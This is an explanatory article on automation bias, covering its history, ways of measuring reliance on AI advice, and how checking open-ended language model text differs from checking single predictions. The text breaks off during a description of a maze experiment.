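# Automation bias in judging open-ended AI output and single predictions

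## What automation bias is, and the two kinds of machine output

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output in place of one's own checking and thinking. Psychologists named it in the 1990s, when they studied how pilots and students worked with cockpit computers that announced faults and recommended responses. Researchers have since looked for it in medicine, law and public administration. It is a bias, not just reliance on a useful tool, because the person often has better information available. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experimental studies, defines it as favouring the machine's recommendation over one's own judgement even when more accurate information contradicts it.

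A spelling checker can show the two kinds of error that automation bias causes. Suppose a writer who has stopped rereading her letters types "form" for "from". The checker does not underline it, because "form" is a word, and she sends the letter. This is an omission error, because she missed a problem that the machine did not point out. Later, the checker underlines a client's surname, which she has spelt correctly, and suggests a common noun instead. She accepts the suggestion, although the client's own letter, with the correct spelling, is open on her desk. This is a commission error, because she acted on a machine output that was wrong.

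Trust, overreliance, complacency and appropriate reliance are related terms with different meanings. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an automated agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, and this definition is still in common use. Overreliance is the behaviour of accepting a wrong output or delegating where one should not. People's behaviour does not always match their trust. A nurse who distrusts a dosing program may follow it because the ward is full, and an accountant who trusts her software may check every total because her firm insists on it. Complacency is slack monitoring of a system that one assumes to be working. Appropriate reliance, the goal, means following the machine when it is right and one's own judgement when the machine is wrong. Researchers have built measures of appropriate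 reliance around single predictions.

### From control rooms to cockpits

Concern about automation bias predates the term. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process industries, with some examples from flight decks. She observed that designers automated a plant because they thought the operator unreliable, then left the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. One of these was to watch the automatic system and step in when it failed.

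Bainbridge gave several reasons why people are bad at supervising automated systems. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log is a poor remedy, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Skills also fade without use, so an operator who takes over in an emergency may be out of practice just when running the plant takes more skill than usual.

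Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, and then asks the operator to check them. He cannot redo the calculation in time, so he can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why it should rely on his judgement here. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She thought that where a human must monitor the details, the computer should make decisions using methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even if this makes it less technically efficient.

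The operator Bainbridge describes fails mostly by not noticing problems. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, added a second failure, in which people follow a machine's recommendation even though the instruments contradict it. They attributed both failures to one bias. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a trial in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The warning system gave a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of fire, but nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

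In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse". They distinguished it from "disuse", which is neglecting or switching off automation that would have helped, and "abuse", which is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the people left working around it. They traced disuse largely to false alarms, which can outnumber real ones when faults are rare. For example, if a fault occurs on one flight in a thousand, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds on 1% of healthy flights, crews will hear about eleven alarms in a thousand flights, of which ten are false. A crew that learns to ignore the alarm as a result will also ignore it when the fault is real.

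### The flight task of 1999

None of this settled whether the aid itself causes the lapses, because people miss things on any dull task, with or without a computer. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick took up the question in an experiment published in 1999. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail a study that matches the published one in its task, number of participants and error rates.

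Eighty undergraduates sat one at a time before a screen with four parts. In one part, they used a joystick to keep two symbols aligned as the target moved, which took most of their attention. In another, they pressed a button each time a square crossing a map passed a waypoint. The third part held gauges, and they pressed a button when an indicator entered a red zone. The fourth part was for the aid, a program that announced events and recommended a response. Only half of the students had the aid, and the experimenters told them that it could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

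Over eight trials of a little more than eight minutes each, the students met 100 events. The experimenters had planted two kinds of fault in the aid: on six events it gave no prompt, and on six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students without the aid faced the same events with nothing but the instruments. The average results per student were these:

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
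|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was correct | 83.03 correct | 71.85 correct |
| 6 events on which the aid gave no prompt | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| 6 events on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 3.92 wrong instructions followed | no instruction to follow |
| All 100 events | 88.67 correct | 83.68 correct |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it, and followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Aviation Today took the same figures from the published paper. Only one student with the aid followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. The discussion section of Skitka's report says the aided students were 65% accurate on the unannounced events, but they missed an average of 2.44 out of six, which makes their accuracy 59%. The 65% looks like the share of wrong instructions followed, reported in the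 wrong place.

The omission result is stronger than the commission result because both groups faced the same six events. The scoring was also lenient, since any response, even pressing the wrong button, counted as noticing. The commission result has no comparison group because people working without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow. It gives a base rate for these students using this aid on this task.

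As the bottom row of the table shows, the aid improved the students' overall performance by about five events in a hundred, but it made them worse on the twelve events where it failed. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how serious the errors on those twelve events would be, which the experiment could not show. The aid's instructions were correct 94% of the time, while the students who had it put the figure, on average, at about 82%. Overestimating the aid's reliability therefore cannot be the whole explanation for why they followed its wrong instructions over instruments they knew to be perfect. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

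The participants in one study were undergraduates earning course credit, and missing a gauge on a desktop computer put no one in danger, so the results may not apply to pilots. The engine-fire trial suggests that training and experience do not remove the problem, though it had no comparison group without the warning system. Both studies used planted errors, so they show how people respond when an aid fails, not how often real aids fail.

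### Effort, attention and trust

Skitka and her colleagues leaned towards explanations from social psychology. People tend to avoid effort. They also work less hard when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing, and this can apparently happen when they share it with a computer and rely on it to catch errors. People also defer to authority, and many think the computer is smarter than they are.

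Researchers mostly treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that the two are overlapping results of how people divide their limited attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as the joystick did in the flight task. It appears in experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it.

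An attentional account fits omission errors well. Commission errors are harder to explain this way, because the person has had a prompt and could check. By 2012 experimenters had evidence of three ways people make these errors: some check few or none of the other instruments, some see the contradiction and discount it, and some look straight at the contradictory reading without taking it in. As a way to reduce the bias, making the evidence easier to reach will help people who never looked, but may do little for people who saw it and discounted it. The theory also remains unsettled. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) still discusses a "cognitive heuristic" account and an "overtrust" account.

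A 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues identified factors that increase or reduce automation bias. According to Romeo and Conti's summary of the review, a general disposition to trust was the strongest driver, while confidence in one's own decision reduced reliance on the machine. Experience may reduce the bias without eliminating it. Complex tasks, heavy workloads and time pressure make it worse. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy study from Georgetown University, adds the user's organisation as a separate factor.

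Studies of radiologists, who examine one scan with a computer's markings on it, found automation bias even in this single task. Many human-factors researchers in this period disagreed, holding that the bias needs several tasks at once, as in a cockpit. A later review by Lyell and Coiera, which Romeo and Conti also summarise, tied the bias more to mental load and to how hard the output is to verify than to the number of tasks. The dispute matters for people who read chatbot answers because they, too, have only one task.

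### People also refuse good advice

People sometimes rely on machines too little, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called "algorithm aversion". In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, and had therefore seen it err, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster they could choose instead. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported "algorithm appreciation", in which people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The preference was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own estimate, and among experienced forecasters.

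The findings conflict less than their names suggest, because the experiments tested different decisions. In the aversion studies, people chose which forecaster to use just after seeing the algorithm make mistakes. In the flight task, the aid was already running, and students chose only whether to check it at a given moment while operating a joystick. The same person could well decline to adopt a system, then stop checking it once an employer has installed it anyway. Romeo and Conti treat over-reliance and under-reliance as two forms of badly calibrated trust and concede that nobody fully understands why such extremes are so common. Studies therefore need to measure overreliance in each setting rather than assume it.

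### One lesion, two outputs

Nearly all of this early evidence comes from aids that deliver one item at a time, such as an alarm, an instruction or a mark on a scan. The systems most people now encounter work differently. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes "general-purpose AI" that performs a wide range of tasks, such as generating text and images, and reports that the leading systems have at least 700 million weekly users. In a hypothetical example of the difference, a doctor has a photograph of a dark mole on a patient's shoulder and two programs that can assess it.

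The first program is an image classifier. Its developers collected photographs of skin lesions, each with a label from a fixed list ("melanoma" or "benign"), and adjusted a neural network's internal numbers to make its outputs match the labels as closely as they could. For a new photograph, the network computes a raw score for each label, and a standard formula converts the scores into shares that add up to one. If the raw score for melanoma is z higher than the score for benign, the share for melanoma is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A difference of about 1.5 gives 0.82, which the doctor sees as "melanoma, 82%".

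This is a single prediction, meaning one label, score or recommendation from a fixed set of options. It is right or wrong, and the doctor can accept or reject it. The 82% matches the patient's actual chance of having melanoma only if about 82 of every 100 lesions with that score turn out to be melanomas, which the developers have to test.

The second program is a language model that accepts images. Its developers trained it on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one, and then trained it further towards answers that people rate as good. The doctor uploads the photograph and asks for an assessment. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the photograph, the request and the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step several hundred times, until the model produces a marker that ends the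 answer. The probability of the whole page is the product of all these steps:

P(page) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × …

where each w is a token and every factor also depends on the photograph and the request. No factor in that product is the probability that the patient has melanoma. If the page contains the words "roughly 80% likely", the model generated them in the same way as the words on either side. And because the software usually picks among the likely tokens partly at random, a second request may bring a different page.

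The doctor receives open-ended output, which is free text with no preset content or length. For example, the text might include a description of an asymmetrical lesion with an irregular border, a width of 7 millimetres, a list of three possible diagnoses with melanoma ranked first, and a recommendation to remove the mole and send it to a pathologist. If the mole is a melanoma but the photograph contains nothing to show scale, the diagnosis is correct and the recommendation reasonable, but the measurement has no basis. A doctor who copies "7 mm" into the patient's record makes a commission error. If she also fails to examine the patient's other moles because the text doesn't mention them, she makes an omission error. She can make both errors while correctly agreeing that this mole is a melanoma.

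## How people accept or reject a single prediction

The doctor looking at "melanoma, 82%" can only accept or reject the label, but she decides in several steps. She usually has her own view from looking at the mole, if only a vague one. If the prediction matches it, she will probably accept it without checking further. If it doesn't, she has to judge whether she or the program is more likely to be right about this mole, and decide whether to look for more evidence, for example by examining it under magnification. People often skip steps. A doctor who sees the label before the mole may never form her own view, which is why some interfaces make people give their own answer before they see the prediction.

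When a machine gives a probability, there is a textbook way to weigh it against one's own view. Suppose a fact-checker is working through a pile of statements, half of which are true. A program puts the chance that one of them is true at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Her own reading points the other way, with odds of 3 to 1 against. If she and the program rely on separate evidence, she should multiply the odds:

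p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − x) × s/(1 − s)

Here x is the program's probability, s is the probability she would give on her own evidence, and p is the combined result. The odds come to 4 × 1/3, or 4 to 3, a probability of 57%. She should answer "true", with little confidence. If she and the program both relied on the same encyclopaedia article, the formula counts that article twice and the result is wrong. Hardly anyone does this arithmetic at work, but researchers use it as a benchmark for people's judgments.

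### When a check pays for itself

Looking for more evidence takes time. It is worth doing when

chance that the machine is wrong × chance that the check finds the error × cost of the error > cost of checking

For example, an insurance company might use a program that labels each claim "pay" or "refuse". A clerk can accept the label or spend ten minutes reading the file, which costs the company £5 of her time. She catches four out of five wrong labels when she reads the file, and a wrong label costs the company £400 on average. If the program is wrong on 5% of claims, a check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × £400 = £16, so she should check. If it is wrong on 1% of claims, a check saves only £3.20, so she should accept the label. The company breaks even on checking when the error rate is about 1.6%.

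| Per 1,000 claims | Program wrong on 5% | Program wrong on 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 50 | 10 |
| Cost of checking every claim | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Savings from the errors a full check finds | £16,000 | £3,200 |
| Cheaper policy | check every claim | check none |
| Wrong labels that reach customers | 10 | 10 |

In the bottom row, the program is five times as accurate as before, but customers receive just as many wrong decisions. The company has gained because it no longer pays for the checks, and by this rule the clerk is right to stop reading files. Automation bias means skipping checks that would have been worth making, so an unchecked error does not prove it.

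That can easily happen, because the clerk does not know the numbers in the rule. She has to guess the error rate from experience, which is hard when errors are rare. At an error rate of 3%, where checking is still worthwhile, about one in five runs of fifty claims contains no wrong labels. The value of checking also depends on how many of the errors she finds. If long stretches of correct labels make her read carelessly, so that she finds two in five errors instead of four in five, checking becomes less worthwhile and the break-even point rises to 3.1%.

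The clerk also spends ten minutes of her own time on each check, while the company and the customer may bear most of the loss from a wrong label. If her only penalty for a mistake is a reprimand that she would pay £50 to avoid, a check is worth £2 to her even when the program is wrong on 5% of claims. A backlog also gives her less reason to check, because she needs the ten minutes for other claims.

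The rule assumes that a check can only help, but a clerk who reads the file may persuade herself that a correct label is wrong.

### Measuring reliance in 100 cases

Researchers usually study how people use a system's advice by having them answer a question, showing them the system's answer, and letting them answer again. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out two simple measures, neither of which accounts for who was right. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the system's answer.

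Two other measures take into account whether the person's first answer and the AI's answer were right. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions from work by Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, among those where the person was first wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the person kept their answer, among cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong.

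Suppose two doctors, Adams and Baker, each label the same 100 moles "malignant" or "benign" with a program's help. Before seeing the program's labels, each doctor is right on 70. The program is right on 80.

| Doctor's first answer | Program's label | Cases | Adams ends with the program's label | Baker ends with the program's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| wrong | right | 22 | 11 | 4 |
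| right | wrong | 12 | 3 | 10 |
| wrong | wrong | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Adams | Baker |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 80/100 = 80% | 80/100 = 80% |
| Switch fraction | 14/34 = 41% | 14/34 = 41% |
| RAIR | 11/22 = 50% | 4/22 = 18% |
| RSR | 9/12 = 75% | 2/12 = 17% |
| Final answers that are right | 78 | 64 |

Adams and Baker agreed with the program equally often and switched their answers equally often, but the program helped Adams and harmed Baker. A hospital that recorded only how often its doctors followed the program could not detect this difference.

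RAIR and RSR have a weakness of their own, because they score each decision in hindsight. A third doctor, Clark, always accepts the program's label. Her RAIR is 100% and her RSR is zero, which looks like pure overreliance, but she gets 80 moles right, two more than Adams. Adams would beat her only if he were better at telling which of the program's labels were wrong. If he could do that perfectly, he would get 92 right, since neither he nor the program was right on the other eight.

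Where the answer is a number, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, the program estimates 40%, and she settles on 30%, the weight is 10/20 = 0.5. A weight of zero means she ignored the advice, and a weight of one means she adopted it completely. If she moves away from the advice, to 15%, the weight is −0.25. If her first estimate matches the program's, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. For the moles, coding "benign" as 0 and "malignant" as 1 gives a weight of one for every switch and zero for every refusal, so each doctor's average over the 34 disagreements is 0.41, the same as the fraction of switches.

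Like the switch fraction, the weight of advice does not depend on how accurate the advice was. A weight of 0.5 makes sense when the person's and the adviser's estimates are independent and about equally accurate, because averaging them cancels some of the errors. It is too low for an excellent adviser and too high for a poor one. People typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice, according to a 2009 study by Soll and Larrick.

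Researchers have not settled on one set of measures or one vocabulary. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the field, lists several names, including "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance", for when a person starts out wrong, receives correct advice and switches to it. According to the review, research on whether the measures are valid across domains is limited. Two studies that report "overreliance" may therefore have counted different things.

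### Experts who gave up right answers

Some of the largest effects of wrong advice come from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

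| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely to follow it than either of the other groups.

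The 60-point gap in the table combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit from right ones. The radiologists read every image with a suggestion, so their unaided accuracy is unknown and the two effects can't be separated. If an inexperienced reader would have got 60% right unaided, for example, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by about 40 points and right ones raised it by about 20.

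The 12 planted errors also made the supposed AI wrong on 30% of the later images. At that rate, the inexperienced readers' overall score would be about 62%. If they behaved the same way with a system that was wrong on 2% of images, they would score about 78%. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses, not as demonstrations. The review discusses them alongside a Swedish screening trial of nearly 106,000 women, in which readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and had a 44% lower workload. The trial and the experiment do not conflict, because a system that is usually right can raise the number of cancers found even if radiologists miss many of its errors.

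In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used the real output of a working model, including its errors. Their 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they repeated the task with the model's estimate on the screen. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because some images came from different collections than its training data. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one kind of DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumour cells.

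In 67 of the 560 assisted ratings, a pathologist crossed the 25% line to agree with the model. This corrected an error in 29 ratings and replaced a right first judgement with a wrong one in 38. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 to get an automation bias rate of about 7%, within the range of 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical specialties. However, the 560 ratings include those where the model was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. Adams's rate would be 3% by the same calculation, since he abandoned a right answer in three of 100 cases, but he followed wrong advice in a quarter of the 12 cases where he could have made this mistake. The pathologists' rate would also be higher if it covered only the ratings where their first judgement was right and the model's advice was wrong.

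The model still helped on average, reducing the error in the pathologists' estimates from about 14 percentage points to about 12. A pathologist's estimates could therefore move closer to the truth on most images and still fall on the wrong side of 25% on a few.

Half of the ratings in each round had a ten-second countdown. The pathologists overturned a right judgement equally often with and without it, in 19 of 280 cases. The resulting errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 28 percentage points from the true value compared with 19. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, since each group had only 19 cases and a wide spread, and the researchers did not test the difference. Reliance did show a statistically significant rise under pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a version of the weight of advice that runs from zero to one. This fits the checking rule, since a countdown makes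 each second of checking harder to spare.

All of these results are weakened by the fact that no pathologist rated the images a second time without the model. Someone who estimated 27% in the first round might have estimated 23% two weeks later without any help, and if the model's figure was also below 25%, the change would count as automation bias. Some of the 38 overturned judgements, and some of the apparent movement towards the model, may therefore be ordinary inconsistency.

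### Fact-checkers who overrode a confident score

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found people rejecting advice they should have followed, whereas experts in the mammography and pathology studies had followed wrong advice. In July 2024, 1,501 adults in the United States judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each participant saw 30 statements. Each statement came with an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true, a link to a Google search and a slider for the participant's own estimate. Participants earned 35 cents for every correct answer, and more accurate estimates also gave them a better chance of winning $20. They learned the right answer after each statement.

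The probabilities came from GPT-4o, then a leading language model, without internet access. The researchers entered "True or False:" followed by each statement. They used the model's next-token probabilities rather than a written answer, dividing the probability of "true" by the total for "true" and "false". They then sorted these raw scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the actual share of true statements in its bin, so that about 80% of the statements shown with a probability of 80% were true. The researchers explained this to the participants and tested whether they had understood it.

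Participants judged 73.5% of the statements correctly, and would have got 73.3% right by copying the score. The totals are almost equal because participants' gains at some scores offset their losses at others. When the score was 50%, and therefore useless, they were right 62% of the time, but when it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than the score alone. In a second experiment that September, every participant judged eight statements under each of five arrangements, one of which limited the score to three values. For statements marked 81%, participants were right 78% of the time, and following the score would have been right 81% of the time. For statements marked 24%, participants were right 73% of the time, and following the score would have been right 76% of the time.

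The loss is only about three percentage points, but these participants knew exactly how reliable the score was and had money at stake. The AI did help them overall. In the second experiment, participants judged 72.3% of statements correctly when they saw a full score, compared with 68.9% when they knew only what share of all the statements was true. Accuracy was 74.9% when the researchers used the model's answers where its confidence was high and left only the uncertain statements to people.

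People might override a good score because they underrate the machine or because they overrate themselves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weight that participants gave to each source. In the odds formula at the start of this section, both sources have an exponent of one. The participants behaved as if the exponent was 0.8 on the AI's odds and 1.6 on their own. The fact-checker facing 4 to 1 for the statement and 3 to 1 against it would then compute

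4^0.8 × (1/3)^1.6 ≈ 0.52

This is a probability of 34%, so she would answer "false", but the correct calculation gives 57% and "true". She has taken the program into account but treated her own evidence as far stronger than it is. The participants' own estimates were also overconfident, since 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. In the researchers' model, correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the neglect of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. The exact split is less certain than the accuracy figures, because the model assumes that all participants combine evidence by the same rule and the researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis.

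Professionals seem to reach the same result for a different reason. In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Alex Moehring described an experiment with more than 225 radiologists and an AI that outperformed about three-quarters of them on chest X-rays. Krass reports that the AI made no difference to their average accuracy. The radiologists weighted their own evidence about right but gave the AI's too little weight. The exponents were 0.87 for their own evidence and 0.26 for the AI's. With the same conflicting evidence, these give 36%, almost the same wrong answer as the fact-checker's. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are open to advice but overrate themselves, though two experiments with different tasks are not enough to confirm this.

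Overriding a model lowers accuracy more as the model improves. In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, on 5,000 of the statements. With web search, it classified 86.4% correctly. If people responded to its scores as they had responded to GPT-4o's in 2024, they would get 83.0% right, 3.4 points less than the model alone. This estimate comes from a calculation rather than an experiment, and people might learn to defer to a model that is so rarely wrong.

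### Looking less when the machine seems sure

The fact-checkers who overrode confident scores also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the score was 100% than when it was 50%. This is sensible under the checking rule, because a confident and well-calibrated score leaves few errors to find. The question is how much worse people's own judgement becomes when they spend less time on a statement.

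In the fact-checking experiments, participants' own evidence became only slightly worse. Showing them the model's scores reduced the average time per statement from about 48 seconds to 45, and the share of statements for which they consulted an outside source from 69% to 63%. The researchers estimate that participants' evidence became less accurate mainly on statements the model confidently rated false, where that evidence would have led them to the right answer about three percentage points less often. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, in which more precise AI assessments reduced people's effort by nearly 40%, an effect he called "falling asleep at the wheel". Overall accuracy in that study was higher with a less precise AI.

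Radiologists' eye movements provide more direct evidence. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, published by AuntMinnie, describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when an AI failed to flag a cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. These omission errors show that checking is a matter of degree. The radiologists examined every case, but less thoroughly, so they were less likely to find an error.

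People who pay less attention are therefore less likely to catch a reliable machine's remaining errors, as in the example of the insurance clerk. But none of these experiments varied only a system's long-run error rate. The fact-checking results are about the model's confidence in individual statements, and the eye-tracking results are about individual missed cancers. They make it plausible that years of work with a very reliable system would reduce vigilance further, but they do not show by how much.

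### Why both errors occur together

Overreliance and underreliance sound like opposites, but the same person can do both, because they occur on different cases. Adams ignored half of the program's useful corrections and accepted a quarter of its harmful ones. Real participants do the same. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave people two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test, with five options each. After answering, participants saw GPT-4o's recommendation and an explanation, and answered again. The researchers arranged for half of the recommendations to be wrong. Where the recommendation differed from the first answer, participants who received it without any added warning accepted 66% of the right recommendations and 56% of the wrong ones. (The second figure includes cases where the first answer was also wrong, so it is not exactly one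 minus RSR.)

These participants' main difficulty was that they could barely tell good advice from bad. They rejected a third of the good advice and accepted more than half of the bad. Telling them to trust the AI less would have led them to accept less bad advice but also to reject more good advice.

The mammography study also found both errors. When the suggested category was right, the inexperienced radiologists gave a wrong one about 20% of the time, and the very experienced radiologists about 18% of the time. Accepting the suggestion would have prevented all of these mistakes. The study is famous for showing overreliance because the 12 wrong suggestions had a much larger effect.

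A machine's confidence also affects which error people make. In the chest X-ray experiment, access to the AI made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain, even though they gave it too little weight overall. Moehring attributes this to radiologists treating the AI's evidence as separate from their own, when both came from the same image. Suppose a faint shadow leads both a radiologist and the AI to put the chance of pneumonia at 60%. If half of such patients have pneumonia and she multiplies the odds from the two estimates, she arrives at 69%, although she has learned nothing new. This double counting does less harm when the AI is confident, because its score is then usually worth following.

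Finally, the studies judge people against different standards. Dratsch and colleagues planted errors and counted how often radiologists accepted them, so every accepted error counts as a failure. Agarwal and colleagues asked which way of using the score would produce the most correct answers over thousands of statements. By that standard, a fact-checker with no strong evidence of her own should accept every score of 81%, even though she will be wrong on 19 statements in 100. In a study that looked only at those 19, she would appear to have extreme automation bias.

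## How checking open-ended text differs from checking one prediction

A fact-checker who accepts a score of 81% is accepting one judgement about one statement. Now suppose the manager of a small charity wants to let the flat above its shop and asks a language model what the law requires of a landlord. She receives two pages on deposits, safety inspections, notice periods and tax. If most of the report is right and some of it is wrong, accepting or rejecting it as a whole doesn't make much sense. She has to decide which sentences to check, and very little on the page helps her choose.

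### Twenty claims instead of one

Suppose the report makes 20 factual claims, each with a 97% chance of being right. (The figure is only an illustration.) If the errors are independent, meaning that an error in one claim makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all 20 claims are right is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

Almost half of such reports therefore contain an error, although tests on single claims would show the model to be right nearly every time. For 95% of reports to be error-free, each claim would need a 99.7% chance of being right.

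The manager has time to check five claims against official guidance. If the report contains exactly one error and she picks the five at random, she has a 5 in 20 chance of finding it. If all five are right, she has learned fairly little, because the chance that the other 15 are all right is 0.97¹⁵, or 63%.

Errors may also cluster, since the claims in a report often depend on one another. A model that takes the charity to be in Scotland when it is in England could get the deposit, the notice period and the rules on eviction wrong together. Suppose that nine reports in ten are free of errors and the tenth contains six. The average claim is still right 97% of the time, but five random checks are now worth much more:

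| | Independent errors | Errors in groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong claims per report | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reports with no wrong claims | 54% | 90% |
| Flawed reports in which five random checks find an error | 31% | 87% |
| Chance that the whole report is right after five checks find nothing | 63% | 99% |

(The 31% is higher than one in four because some flawed reports contain several errors.)

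If errors cluster, the manager should spread her checks across the report, since five checks on tax will miss six errors about notice. If she finds one error, she should also check everything related to it. If errors are independent, finding one is not evidence about the other claims. She can't tell from reading the report whether its errors cluster, so five successful checks could justify near-certainty or only modest confidence.

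### No probabilities, no alternatives, no first answer

A probability beside each claim would help her choose what to check. Suppose 15 of the claims are each 99% likely to be right and the other five are each 91% likely. The average is still 97%, and the chance of a report without errors is still 54%. But if she knew to check those five, she would find a lone error about 77% of the time instead of 25%. Language models usually don't give these probabilities, and they write doubtful sentences as fluently as reliable ones. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) find several methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty promising, but consider the problem harder than it was for earlier systems that predict a label.

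Unlike the doctor looking at a mole, the manager also has no answer of her own to compare with the machine's. She asked the model because she didn't know the law. To form a view on all 20 points, she would have to do the research she wanted to avoid. She may know something about deposits, but on most points she knows nothing that would contradict a wrong sentence.

A reader who finds an error in open-ended text still lacks the right answer. A manager who rejects a sentence about the notice period knows only that the stated period is wrong, whereas a doctor who rejects "malignant" is left with "benign" because there are only two labels.

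Omissions are even harder to find. Suppose the law requires a yearly gas inspection and the report doesn't mention it. The manager could check all 20 claims, find every one correct and still break the law. In the 1999 flight task, students could look at the gauges to discover an event that the aid had not announced. The manager has no equivalent source to check unless she gets a checklist from somewhere else, and a report that reads well gives her no particular reason to look for one.

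In a conversation, there may be no moment when the user accepts the model's advice. Suppose a renter asks about tenancies, and the model's first answer describes one with a fixed term. Her next three questions are about fixed terms, and she ends up signing a fixed-term contract without ever comparing it with a month-to-month tenancy. She never decided to follow a recommendation, because the model never made one. Ibrahim and colleagues give this gradual influence on how people frame a problem as one reason chatbots fit poorly into the usual picture of an adviser and a judge, which has a clear line between advice and decision.

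### The cost of checking, tested with mazes

The number of claims the manager checks will depend partly on how much work each check takes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, start from much the same comparison as the checking rule for insurance claims, with mental effort as the main downside. In their account, a person can do a task alone, check the machine's answer, or accept it unchecked. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. If reading the explanation is as hard as doing the task, many people will skip it. This could explain why earlier experiments often found that explanations did not reduce overreliance.

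The researchers tested the idea on 731 people recruited online, in five experiments with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to say which one the path from the start led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw an explanation, a highlighted line from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

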